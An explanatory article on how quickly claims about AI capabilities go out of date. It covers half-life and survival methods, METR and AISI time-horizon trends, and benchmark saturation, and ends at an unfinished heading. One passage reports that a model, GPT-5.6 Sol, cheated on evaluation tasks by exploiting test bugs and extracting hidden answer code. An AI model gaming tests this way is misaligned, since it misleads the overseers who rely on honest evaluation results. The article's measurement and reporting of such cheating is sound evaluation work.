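# How Fast Evidence and Claims About AI Capabilities Go Out of Date

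## What does it mean for a claim about AI to go stale?

A claim about artificial intelligence (AI) goes stale when AI systems have changed so much that the original test no longer supports it. Claims about what AI systems can do, and the harm they might cause, rest on tests of particular systems on particular dates. Developers release new systems every few weeks or months, but studies often take a year or more to appear, and people keep citing them long afterwards. How quickly claims go stale matters to anyone who acts on them, such as a hospital choosing software or a government drafting rules.

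*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) gives a hypothetical example. In September 2024, a researcher puts a set of questions to GPT-4o, a language model (a program that learns from text to produce text) made by OpenAI, and it gets 68% of them right. The statement "GPT-4o scored 68% in September 2024" will stay true because it describes one model at one date. "Language models score 68%" can become false, even if the experiment was sound, because it is in the present tense and covers a group of systems that changes with every release. General wording of this kind is very common. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) estimates that 52.5% of the abstracts it audited state their conclusions in terms of "AI" as a category.

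The same thing happened to a real experiment. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 UK adults between 21 August and 14 October 2024. Each participant read everyday medical scenarios, named conditions that might explain them and chose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than the control group.

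*Nature Medicine* published the study on 9 February 2026, almost sixteen months after the last participant finished. Axios' news story *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* described the result as a finding that "AI often gave wrong health advice". The story also included New York Times columnist Kevin Roose's objection that the participants had used only those three models. By then, OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, was using GPT-5.2.

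Roose's objection is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given date. GPT-4o was a frontier model when OpenAI released it in May 2024 but was no longer one in February 2026. Researchers usually compare models on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The score depends on both the model and the elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, computing budget and agent software that testers use to bring out what the model can do. Gringras and Salahshoor cite work by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which changing the elicitation affected results on some multi-step tasks much more than changing the model version did. A claim such as "GPT-4o can't do this" may therefore become false without any new release, because somebody has set up the old model better.

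It also helps to distinguish capability claims from risk claims. A capability claim is about what a system can do under stated conditions, for example that GPT-4o identifies a relevant condition when given the full scenario, while a risk claim is about harm. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, two people sent a model very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room. How often such inconsistency hurts someone depends on the model, but also on what users type, whether they follow the advice and what safeguards the product has. The risk can therefore rise or fall, making a claim about it stale, even if capability scores don't change. A claim that a system is safe because it cannot do X also depends on a capability claim, so it no longer holds once the system can do X.

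### Four ways for a claim to fail

A claim can go stale by becoming false. Iacono compares the scores OpenAI reported for two of its models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems. GPT-4o scored 33.2%, and GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, scored 74.9%. The test set-ups differed, so the gap is not a precise measure of progress. Still, the claim that language models fail at most of these problems matched GPT-4o's result but was false by the time GPT-5 came out.

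The number in a claim can also become wrong while the general point still holds. "Language models solve a third of these problems" needs correcting as soon as some model solves 45%, but "they fail at most of them" is still true. Precise figures are useful but go out of date sooner, so the same test result can support a precise claim that lasts a month and a looser one that lasts a year.

Sometimes a claim stays true but its test stops being informative. Language models now get nearly perfect marks on medical licensing exams, so "This model passes the exam" is correct but no longer helps anyone tell the best models apart. This is called saturation. The exam also had a weakness from the start, because a high score does not guarantee that people using the model will do well. Bean and colleagues tested models on exam questions about the same conditions that appeared in the scenarios they gave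 to people. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while people using it succeeded less than 20% of the time.

Finally, a claim can describe a system that few people still use. OpenAI (2026) removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, four days after the medical study came out. By then only 0.1% of users still chose it, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Developers could still reach the model through OpenAI's programming interface, but a finding about how the public fares with GPT-4o now described a product that almost no member of the public would use.

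Researchers counting stale claims must decide which of these to include. Those who count only false claims will find that claims about AI last much longer than those who also count outdated numbers will, though both approaches are valid.

### Model age and claim currency

Model age is the time from the release of the newest model a study tested to the study's publication. For the medical experiment, it was about 21 months, counting from the release of GPT-4o. That is older than usual but not extreme. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) cites Kim and colleagues' analysis of 5,343 medical papers, which found a median model age of 14.2 months.

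Claim currency is how far a conclusion is still supported after models, tools and products have changed. Unlike model age, which applies to a whole paper and can be calculated from dates, currency is judged separately for each claim by considering what that claim depends on.

A claim's age does not determine whether it is stale. Gringras and Salahshoor point out that findings about models behind the frontier can still be true. Iacono notes that a 500-day-old study may still be the best authority on the system it examined, while a benchmark result 20 days old may already mislead. That can happen if the company passes some requests to a different model without disclosing it, if the testers left out what software surrounded the model, or if they drew a conclusion about "AI" from one system. In the medical experiment, the accuracy figures for GPT-4o are a poor guide to current chatbots, but the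 finding that exam scores failed to predict how well people did with a chatbot might well hold for newer ones. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether users would benefit, which only a new experiment can settle.

### The half-life formula

In physics, the half-life of a radioactive substance is the time in which half of its atoms decay. The half-life $h$ of a set of claims is the time after which half of the claims in the set no longer hold as worded. If $S(t)$ is the share still valid after time $t$, then

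$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

If a set of claims has a half-life of 12 months, 71% of them still hold after six months, 50% after a year, 25% after two years and 12.5% after three. The formula applies to the set as a whole and doesn't predict when any one claim will go stale.

The formula assumes that every claim that still holds has the same chance of failing in the next month, however old it is. If $\lambda$ is the risk per unit of time, the share of claims that still hold, $S$, shrinks at the rate $dS/dt = -\lambda S$, which gives $S(t) = e^{-\lambda t}$. Setting $S(h) = 1/2$ at the half-life $h$ gives $\lambda = \ln 2 / h$. A half-life of 12 months means a 5.6% chance of failure each month.

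An atom's risk of decaying stays constant over time because atoms do not wear out. It is doubtful that the same holds for claims. For example, the claim "no model scores above 50% on this test" is in little danger while the best model scores 10%, but its risk rises over time as scores improve, and by the time the best model reaches 48% the claim is close to becoming false.

For mixed sets, a single half-life errs in the other direction, by underestimating how many claims survive. If half of the claims have a half-life of six months and the other half have one of five years, half of the whole set has failed after 1.3 years. With a half-life of 1.3 years, the formula predicts that 6% of the claims will still stand after 5.2 years. The true figure is 24%, because nearly all the claims remaining by then are ones with the five-year half-life. A reader who relied on the single half-life would discard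 a lot of good evidence.

A median survival time can be estimated without that assumption. The standard tool is the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when following patients. Each time a claim fails, the researcher multiplies the share of claims estimated to have survived so far by the fraction of claims under observation that did not fail at that moment. Claims that are still valid when observation ends count for as long as they were observed and then leave the calculation, which statisticians call censoring.

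Here is a small made-up case with ten claims:

- In month 4 one of the ten fails, so the share is 0.90.
- Three recent claims then run out of follow-up, which leaves six.
- In month 9 two of the six fail, and the share becomes 0.90 × 4/6 = 0.60.
- In month 14 one of the remaining four fails, and it becomes 0.60 × 3/4 = 0.45.

The survival curve drops below one half at 14 months, which is the median survival time. Counting failures alone would give only four in ten, too few to calculate a median.

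### Where the idea came from

The idea of a half-life for knowledge comes from library science. Burton and Kebler (1960), in *The “half‐life” of some scientific and technical literatures*, considered the analogy between radioactive decay and the ageing of scientific literature, to help librarians plan their collections. They are often wrongly credited with inventing the concept. Száva‐Kováts (2002), in *Unfounded attribution of the “half‐life” index‐number of literature obsolescence*, documents that others had used the term before them, that they granted the idea only "some validity", and that they argued against the term because the half-life of literature differs in nature from that of radioactive material. Burton proposed "median age" instead in 1961.

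Line (1970), in *The ‘Half‐Life’ of Periodical Literature*, explains that literature falls out of use rather than disintegrating, so its half-life usually means the period in which half of the literature now in active use was published. If half of the papers that chemists cite this year appeared in the last eight years, the half-life is eight years. This measures which papers people use, and it can badly mislead about which results are still true. Researchers in a fast-growing field will cite mostly recent papers even if every old result still holds. Line also relays a warning that studies had produced widely different half-lives, many of them valid only for the sample studied.

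Medical researchers later measured something closer to what a reader of AI claims wants to know, which is when a summary of the evidence needs updating. *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (Shojania, Sampson and colleagues, 2007) covered 100 systematic reviews, which gather the trials on a question and assess them together, dated from 1995 to 2005. Each review evaluated a drug, device or procedure and drew only on randomised or quasi-randomised controlled trials, with a median of 13 studies per review. The researchers looked for the first "signal" that each review needed updating.

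*Definitions and Criteria for Signals for Updating Systematic Reviews* (2007) set out what counted as a signal that a review needed updating. For the numerical signals, the researchers added the new trials to the old calculation and checked whether a main outcome, or any result on deaths, had gained or lost statistical significance, or whether the size of the effect had changed by at least half. They ignored changes in significance when the result had barely crossed the threshold. A treatment that had seemed to cut deaths by 30% and now seemed to cut them by 10% would count as a signal, because the effect had shrunk by more than half.

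Other signals were about wording. The team placed each conclusion on a five-point scale:

- definitely effective
- probably or possibly effective
- uncertain
- probably or possibly ineffective
- definitely ineffective

A move of two or more categories counted as "potentially invalidating", meaning that doctors should stop acting on the review. Evidence of harm serious enough to rule out the treatment, or the arrival of a clearly better one, also counted as potentially invalidating. A move of one category or an important new caveat about who benefits counted as a "major" change. "Promising", "likely" and "possibly" all belonged to the same category, so that switching between them would not count as a change in the evidence.

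Shojania and colleagues found a signal that an update was needed for 57 of the 100 reviews, and the median time without one was 5.5 years (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 7.6). A signal appeared within two years of publication for 23% of reviews, within one year for 15%, and before publication for 7%. Measured from the end of the literature search, only 4% had a signal within one year and 11% within two, so much of the early obsolescence was due to publication delay. A weakness of the study is that no specialists in the medical topics helped judge whether a review needed an update.

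Later work examined single conclusions instead of whole reviews. For *Hirsch Index and Truth Survival in Clinical Research*, Poynard, Thabut and colleagues (2010) took 474 conclusions about liver disease from papers published between 1945 and 1999. Liver specialists judged each one true, obsolete or false without seeing its date, journal or authors. The conclusions had a half-life of 45 years. For *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations*, McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues (2024) tracked 1,182 recommendations that NICE, England's health guidance body, kept under continuous review during the pandemic. Their median lifespan was much shorter, at 739 days, and only 335 days for recommendations about drugs. *Strategies for monitoring and updating clinical practice guidelines* reviews the results of an earlier study by Shekelle and colleagues, which followed 17 sets of clinical guidelines.

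These studies also make it possible to check the constant-risk assumption. The last column below applies the half-life formula to each median.

| Study | Median | Checked at | Still standing | Formula predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shojania and colleagues, reviews | 5.5 years | 2 years | 77% | 78% |
| Shekelle and colleagues, guidelines | 5.8 years | 3.6 years | 90% | 65% |
| Poynard and colleagues, conclusions | 45 years | 20 years | 85% | 73% |
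| McFarlane and colleagues, recommendations | 739 days | 781 days | 25% | 48% |

The formula fits the reviews well but the guidelines poorly, because the guidelines stayed valid for years and then lapsed close together. This clustering was most extreme for the COVID-19 recommendations, a quarter of which lapsed within six weeks of the median, many probably because they were withdrawn in bulk. Claims about AI seem likely to lapse in clusters too, since one strong new model can overturn many of them in a day.

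### What a study of AI claims would need

A comparable study would start with a sample of sentences whose dates are known, chosen by a fixed rule from papers and official assessments and quoted exactly. It would need a written standard for failure, and the medical one adapts fairly easily. The five-point scale could run from "definitely can" to "definitely cannot". The rule about a change of half needs more care, because a rise from 90% to 95% changes the score only slightly but halves the errors. The researchers would have to choose one measure beforehand, and record separately whether a claim had become false, included a wrong number, relied on a saturated test or described an abandoned system.

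Researchers measuring how fast claims go stale would also have to say what date they count from. Testing, the evidence cut-off and publication can be more than a year apart, and the medical reviews show how much the choice among them affects the early failures. The date of failure matters as well. Poynard and colleagues had to revise their method after a critic pointed out that a conclusion judged obsolete at the end of the study might have been obsolete for decades.

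The hardest part is getting the new evidence. When a conclusion about a drug fails, it is usually because people have learned more about the same substance, but a claim about AI can fail because the models have changed, even if the original test was flawless. To find out whether the claim still holds, somebody has to run the old test on newer models with comparable elicitation, and researchers seldom do. Iacono audited 40 papers and reports, and only three clearly included a rerun of part of the evaluation on a successor model. Without a rerun, the claim's status is unknown, and counting it as still true would make AI evidence look more durable than it is.

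No one has done such a study yet. Iacono uses "half-lives" only as a metaphor and doesn't estimate a rate of decay. For now, a half-life for AI claims has to be calculated, and the result depends first of all on how fast the systems are improving.

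## How fast is the length of tasks AI can complete growing?

The best-known estimate comes from METR, which in late 2026 puts the doubling time for the length of task the best models can complete at roughly four months, down from seven months in March 2025. This length, called the time horizon, is measured by how long a human expert takes on tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Models do seem to be improving faster, but METR has also changed its tasks and the range of years it uses to fit the trend, and both changes affect the estimate.

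### How METR estimates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. The easiest, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password, take a person a few seconds. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour, and the longest task takes around 30 hours. Nearly all the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program scores the results.

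METR starts by timing professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, as they attempt the tasks. It takes the geometric mean time of the successful attempts as the length of each task. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.) The first version used more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours, though the researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks themselves.

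These professionals are new to the code they work on, which makes them slow. When METR gave its contractors real problems from its own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A "two-hour task" therefore takes a new hire or freelancer two hours, but someone who knows the code might need less than half an hour.

Next, an AI agent attempts the same tasks. The agent is a model plus software that lets the model run commands and see what happens. The agent made about eight attempts per task in the 2025 paper and now makes six, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Each attempt counts as a success or a failure.

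METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that turns the length of a task into a probability of success:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\ln H - \ln T)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $T$ is the time a human takes, $H$ is the model's 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Fitting the curve to the agent's results gives $H$ and $\beta$. When $T = H$, the bracket is zero, so $p$ is 50%. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

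For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the 2025 paper, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Those two points imply a $\beta$ of about 1. The curve then predicts success on about a third of two-hour tasks and 9% of ten-hour tasks.

A horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take people, not how long an AI can work on its own. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might finish a two-hour task in much less time. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and an AI's success rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

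The last step is to plot each frontier model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line to the logarithms:

$$\ln H = a + b\,d$$

where $d$ is the release date in days. A straight line on this scale is exponential growth, and the doubling time is $\ln 2 / b$. For 13 models from 2019 to early 2025, Kwa and colleagues got 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249. That is growth of about 3.3 times a year. The doubling time for the 80% horizon was almost identical, at 213 days.

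The estimated growth rate is more reliable than any single model's time horizon. If METR chose tasks that are easy for AI, every model's horizon would be too long, but the growth rate would be about the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by allowing for errors in the estimates of how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

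Each doubling may also not represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus had horizons roughly in that easier range. If Fithian is right, even a constant doubling time since then would mean that models were improving faster.

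### From seven months to 131 days

The seven-month doubling time always depended on which years were included. When Kwa and colleagues fitted the trend only to models from 2023 onwards and left out the very short tasks, they got 191 days. With 2024 models alone they got 104 days, but they thought that period was too short to be a good basis for extrapolation. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time on METR's tasks was about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025.

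| Task set | Models fitted | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2019 to early 2025 | 212 days |
| Original, without the shortest tasks | 2023 to early 2025 | 191 days |
| Original | 2024 only | 104 or about 185 days |
| Original | 2025, to August | about 135 days |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2023 | 131 days |

The two figures for 2024 differ by nearly a factor of two, even though they cover the same tasks. Only a handful of frontier models come out in a year, so the estimate depends heavily on which ones an analyst includes.

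By the start of 2026, the best models were becoming too capable for METR's original tasks to measure well. Most of those tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which kept the method but added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones. METR's estimate of the doubling time for models released since 2023 then became 131 days, or 4.3 months.

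That is growth of about sevenfold a year. The commentary *METR Time Horizons* gave tenfold a year as the headline figure for the same release, which would need a doubling time of about 110 days. Both are much faster than 3.3-fold, but after two years sevenfold and tenfold annual growth differ by a factor of two.

About a quarter of the drop from 212 to 131 days comes from the fitting period, because starting in 2023 had already lowered the estimate to 191 days on the original data. This split is approximate because that fit also dropped the shortest tasks. The other 60 days come from the new tasks and the 2025 models together. The models probably account for much of this, since ryan_greenblatt's figure of 135 days for 2025 used the old tasks.

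### The UK's cybersecurity series

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a similar series on different tasks, which require models to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, for example by working out what a program does without seeing its source code. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It mainly reports the 80% horizon, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

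In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when "reasoning" models that work through a problem before answering first appeared. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether these results are a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

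AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model reads and writes. The cap makes old and new models comparable, but it's low. In its larger tests, which simulate attacks on small company networks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and thinks even more would probably help. Recent models gain the most from a higher limit, so the cap probably makes growth look slower as well as horizons shorter. Without the cap, though, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

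The estimate also relies on very few long tasks. Only six take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the cap. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt with the cap, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI lifted it.

To check whether one unusual model was driving the trend, AISI refitted the pre-Mythos data leaving out one model at a time. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which suggests that no single model was driving it. The check doesn't show whether the result depends on the choice of tasks, because every refit used the same six long tasks and the same human times.

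AISI also refitted METR's data from late 2024 onwards, at 80% reliability, and got a doubling time of 4.2 months, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included. Two sets of tasks, built by different organisations, therefore gave similar growth rates for about the same period. Because both series test some of the same models, their agreement is better evidence that the rate doesn't depend on the choice of tasks than that the trend will last.

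A trend line based on release dates, like METR's, can also miss progress between versions of the same model. After its first report on Mythos Preview, AISI tested a later version of the model. That version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at a simulated network attack that no model had completed before.

### The measurement ceiling

METR ran into the same shortage of long tasks. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, testers need tasks that the model often fails. Once a model solves most of the longest tasks, the 50% point lies beyond the range of the data, so the estimate depends on the shape of the fitted curve and on a few hard tasks.

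METR's intervals have widened. They used to extend about a factor of two either side of the estimate. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, was about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than twelve times the bottom, a difference of 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at four months per doubling.

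For Claude Mythos Preview, METR's interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. When METR added the model to its results page in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the 1.1 tasks.

With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended mostly on how METR scored cheating. The model sometimes exploited bugs in the test instead of solving the task. In one case it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, and worked out the horizon in three ways:

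- Counting cheating as failure, which is METR's normal practice, gave 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40).
- Throwing out the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400).
- Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours.

METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure makes sense because cheating doesn't complete the task, but a model that cheats may still have been able to do the work honestly. Discarding those attempts avoids this problem, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most. The third figure is hard to defend as a measure of ability to do the work.

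Some frontier models have no time-horizon score. An evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks, and METR doesn't promise to cover every release. In the spring of 2026, its results page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a measurement. The published trend can also change when METR tests nothing new. According to the same page, METR corrected a mistake in its statistical fitting in March 2026 that had affected the measurements.

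### The November 2026 revision

METR responded to the ceiling with a new set of tasks called TH2. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones. It also includes more open-ended work, and models still did worse than people on some of it.

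The length of tasks AI can complete now doubles about every 3.6 months, according to a figure from the news outlet The Information cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal also reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The doubling time deserves some caution because it is second-hand, and we would need an uncertainty interval and a list of the models fitted to tell whether 3.6 months really differs from 4.

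A rough comparison suggests that the revision was modest. The doubling time on the 1.1 tasks was 4.3 months for models since 2023. AISI's refit of METR's data gave 4.2 months from late 2024, or 4 months with Mythos Preview added. The November figure is about 0.4 months shorter than that, a gap that the new tasks and the later 2026 models would together account for. AISI used the 80% horizon, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a difference this small could easily come from the choice of tasks or years. The November figure is therefore good evidence that fast growth continued through 2026, but only weak evidence that it sped up again.

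### Faster progress at Anthropic

Stronger evidence of a recent speed-up comes from internal data that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shared with METR, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic's capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the interval around that estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

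The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single scale so that models from different dates can be compared. On Anthropic's version, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before. The index doesn't measure task length, so this doesn't mean that the time horizon's doubling time has halved.

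Accounts of the report differ on which earlier period it compared recent progress with. Mowshowitz says it was March 2024 to October 2025, while Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says it was the previous twelve months. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. The same recent progress looks like a bigger acceleration when the comparison period is slower.

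Outsiders can check only part of METR's evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR could still publish its overall conclusions. It thought AI was probably responsible for much of the acceleration, but EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR cited no decisive evidence.

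Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress was otherwise unchanged. AISI was uncertain about the same point. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out. If he is right, public trend lines lag behind actual progress because they leave out the newest systems and average recent progress with older, slower progress. For example, if the rate of progress doubles halfway through a two-year period, a straight line fitted to the whole period will show a rate 25% below the current one.

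### How the growth rate itself goes out of date

Forecasts based on the old doubling time have proved too low. A forecast made in March 2025 that started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes and doubled every seven months would have given a horizon of about eight hours in November 2026. The reported horizon of a working week is about five times as long. The two figures come from different task sets, so the ratio is approximate, but the change of tasks is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

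Kwa and colleagues extrapolated that models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. Going from a horizon of 40 hours to 167 hours takes about two more doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would get there in the middle of 2027.

Even a forecast that allowed for faster progress seemed too low to its author within two months. On 14 January 2026, Cotra gave 24 hours as her median guess for the longest 50% horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours, but she guessed higher in case progress had sped up. By 5 March, after METR had estimated a 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6, she had written in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

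News coverage of the November update said METR's original chart showed task length doubling every four months. The chart that the update replaced did show that, but the first one METR published showed a doubling every seven months. "Task length doubles every seven months" was a fair summary in March 2025 but is now wrong by nearly a factor of two. It is still correct to say that task length doubled every 212 days between 2019 and early 2025 on METR's original tasks.

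## How long does a benchmark stay informative?

A well-known AI benchmark now tends to stay informative for between a few months and two years, though nobody has measured a median. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a staff discussion, one participant estimates that most benchmarks last months and very good ones a year or two. This is the impression of people who build benchmarks, and there isn't yet enough published data for a proper estimate. Nearly every test has a ceiling problem like the 16-hour limit on METR's tasks.

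### Why a high score sets only a lower limit

A benchmark separates models well only while it is neither too easy nor too hard for them. A bad model and a terrible one both score 0%, as Epoch AI explains, and a very good model and an even better one both score 100%. (On a multiple-choice test with four options the bottom is 25%, because guessing gets that much.)

A score near the ceiling shows that a model can answer nearly all the questions on the test, but not how much more it can do. This matters most for safety, because once a model passes a test for a dangerous ability, the score can't show how far past the threshold the model is.

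### Beating people, bunching at the top and broken tests

A benchmark can still be useful for comparing models after they pass the human baseline, which is one of three events that news stories often treat as the end of a benchmark. Suppose experts score 65% on a test and the three best models score 70%, 78% and 86%. All three models have beaten the experts, but their scores are still far enough apart to rank them clearly.

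A benchmark is saturated when the best models' scores bunch together near the highest achievable score. If the scores bunch lower down, researchers call it stagnation, which can end when a new kind of model pulls ahead. Akhtar and Reuel (2026), in conference slides on benchmark saturation, give the first version of the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles as an example of stagnation.

A test can also become invalid. Wrong answer keys hold scores down. If 10% of the key is wrong, models may bunch at 90% even when they can solve every problem. Leaked answers push scores up. OpenAI found both faults in SWE-bench Verified, the set of programming problems on which GPT-5 scored 74.9%. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected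 correct solutions. A plateau on such a benchmark is weak evidence that models have stopped improving.

### A formula for saturation

The most systematic study is *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, which Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports in which major developers described their models. They kept the text-only benchmarks that had appeared in at least five reports and had usable leaderboards, then added others to fill gaps, for a total of 60. A team of 23 researchers helped record the benchmarks' properties, and the study used 14 of those properties in the analysis, including age, number of questions, who wrote the questions and whether the answers are public.

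To measure saturation, they compare the best score on a benchmark, $s_1$, with the fifth best, $s_5$. If the benchmark has $n$ questions, the formulas are:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

$SE$ estimates how much the gap between the two scores could vary by chance, and $R$ is the actual gap divided by $SE$. The saturation index $S$ is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with $SE$ and close to 0 when it is large. The researchers call saturation "high" when $S$ is at least 0.7 and "very high" when it is at least 0.9.

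On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth best 98.2%. That makes $SE$ 3.4 percentage points and $R$ about 0.3, so $S$ is 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 expert-level questions from many disciplines, the best model led the fifth best by 11.4 points, and $S$ is only 0.22.

By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. That count depends a lot on one choice in the formula. The usual standard error divides by $n$, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by $\sqrt{n}$ so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate. If we divide by $n$ instead, the index for MATH-500 drops from 0.92 to 0.14 for the same scores, which counts as "low" saturation.

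In the conference paper's check of this, switching to $n$ kept the benchmarks in a similar order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same category out of five. Using the top three models instead of the top five kept 48.3% in the same category. Most of the others moved to a neighbouring one. The index is therefore a decent way to rank benchmarks by saturation, but the finding that "nearly half are saturated" is much less reliable than it sounds.

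The count also includes some benchmarks on which scores have stalled below the maximum. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far in place of the highest possible score, so their formula doesn't measure whether there is room for improvement. LiveBench, which its makers update regularly to keep answers from leaking, has an index of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%.

Akhtar and colleagues' February preprint had the same headline results as the conference version but not the sensitivity check. It defined a benchmark as saturated when future improvements are "not possible". The conference version requires only that the benchmark can't reliably detect further improvements, which is easier to defend.

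### Older benchmarks are somewhat more saturated

Of the benchmarks released in the previous 24 months, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old. The paper doesn't give the share for the ages in between, but its other figures imply about half. The average index rose only from 0.51 in the youngest group to 0.52 in the middle group and 0.60 in the oldest, and the trend was not statistically significant. But in a regression that considered the properties together, age and the number of questions were the two most consistent predictors.

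These figures show an association with age but don't give a median lifespan. Akhtar and colleagues looked at each benchmark's leaderboard once, so they know whether it was saturated then but not when it became saturated. A Kaplan–Meier survival curve would need the month when each benchmark's top scores first bunched together.

The age groups give contradictory estimates of a benchmark's half-life. If benchmarks saturated at a constant rate, the younger group would imply a half-life of at most 30 months, because 42.9% of its benchmarks had saturated within 24 months. The older group would imply at least 53 months, because 45.5% of its benchmarks were still unsaturated after 60 months or more.

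The groups are small, so chance could explain some of the difference. Another likely reason is that older benchmarks were used on much weaker models in their first years. The selection rules probably also exclude many of the shortest-lived benchmarks, since one that saturated within months might never have appeared in five developers' reports.

### What protected a benchmark

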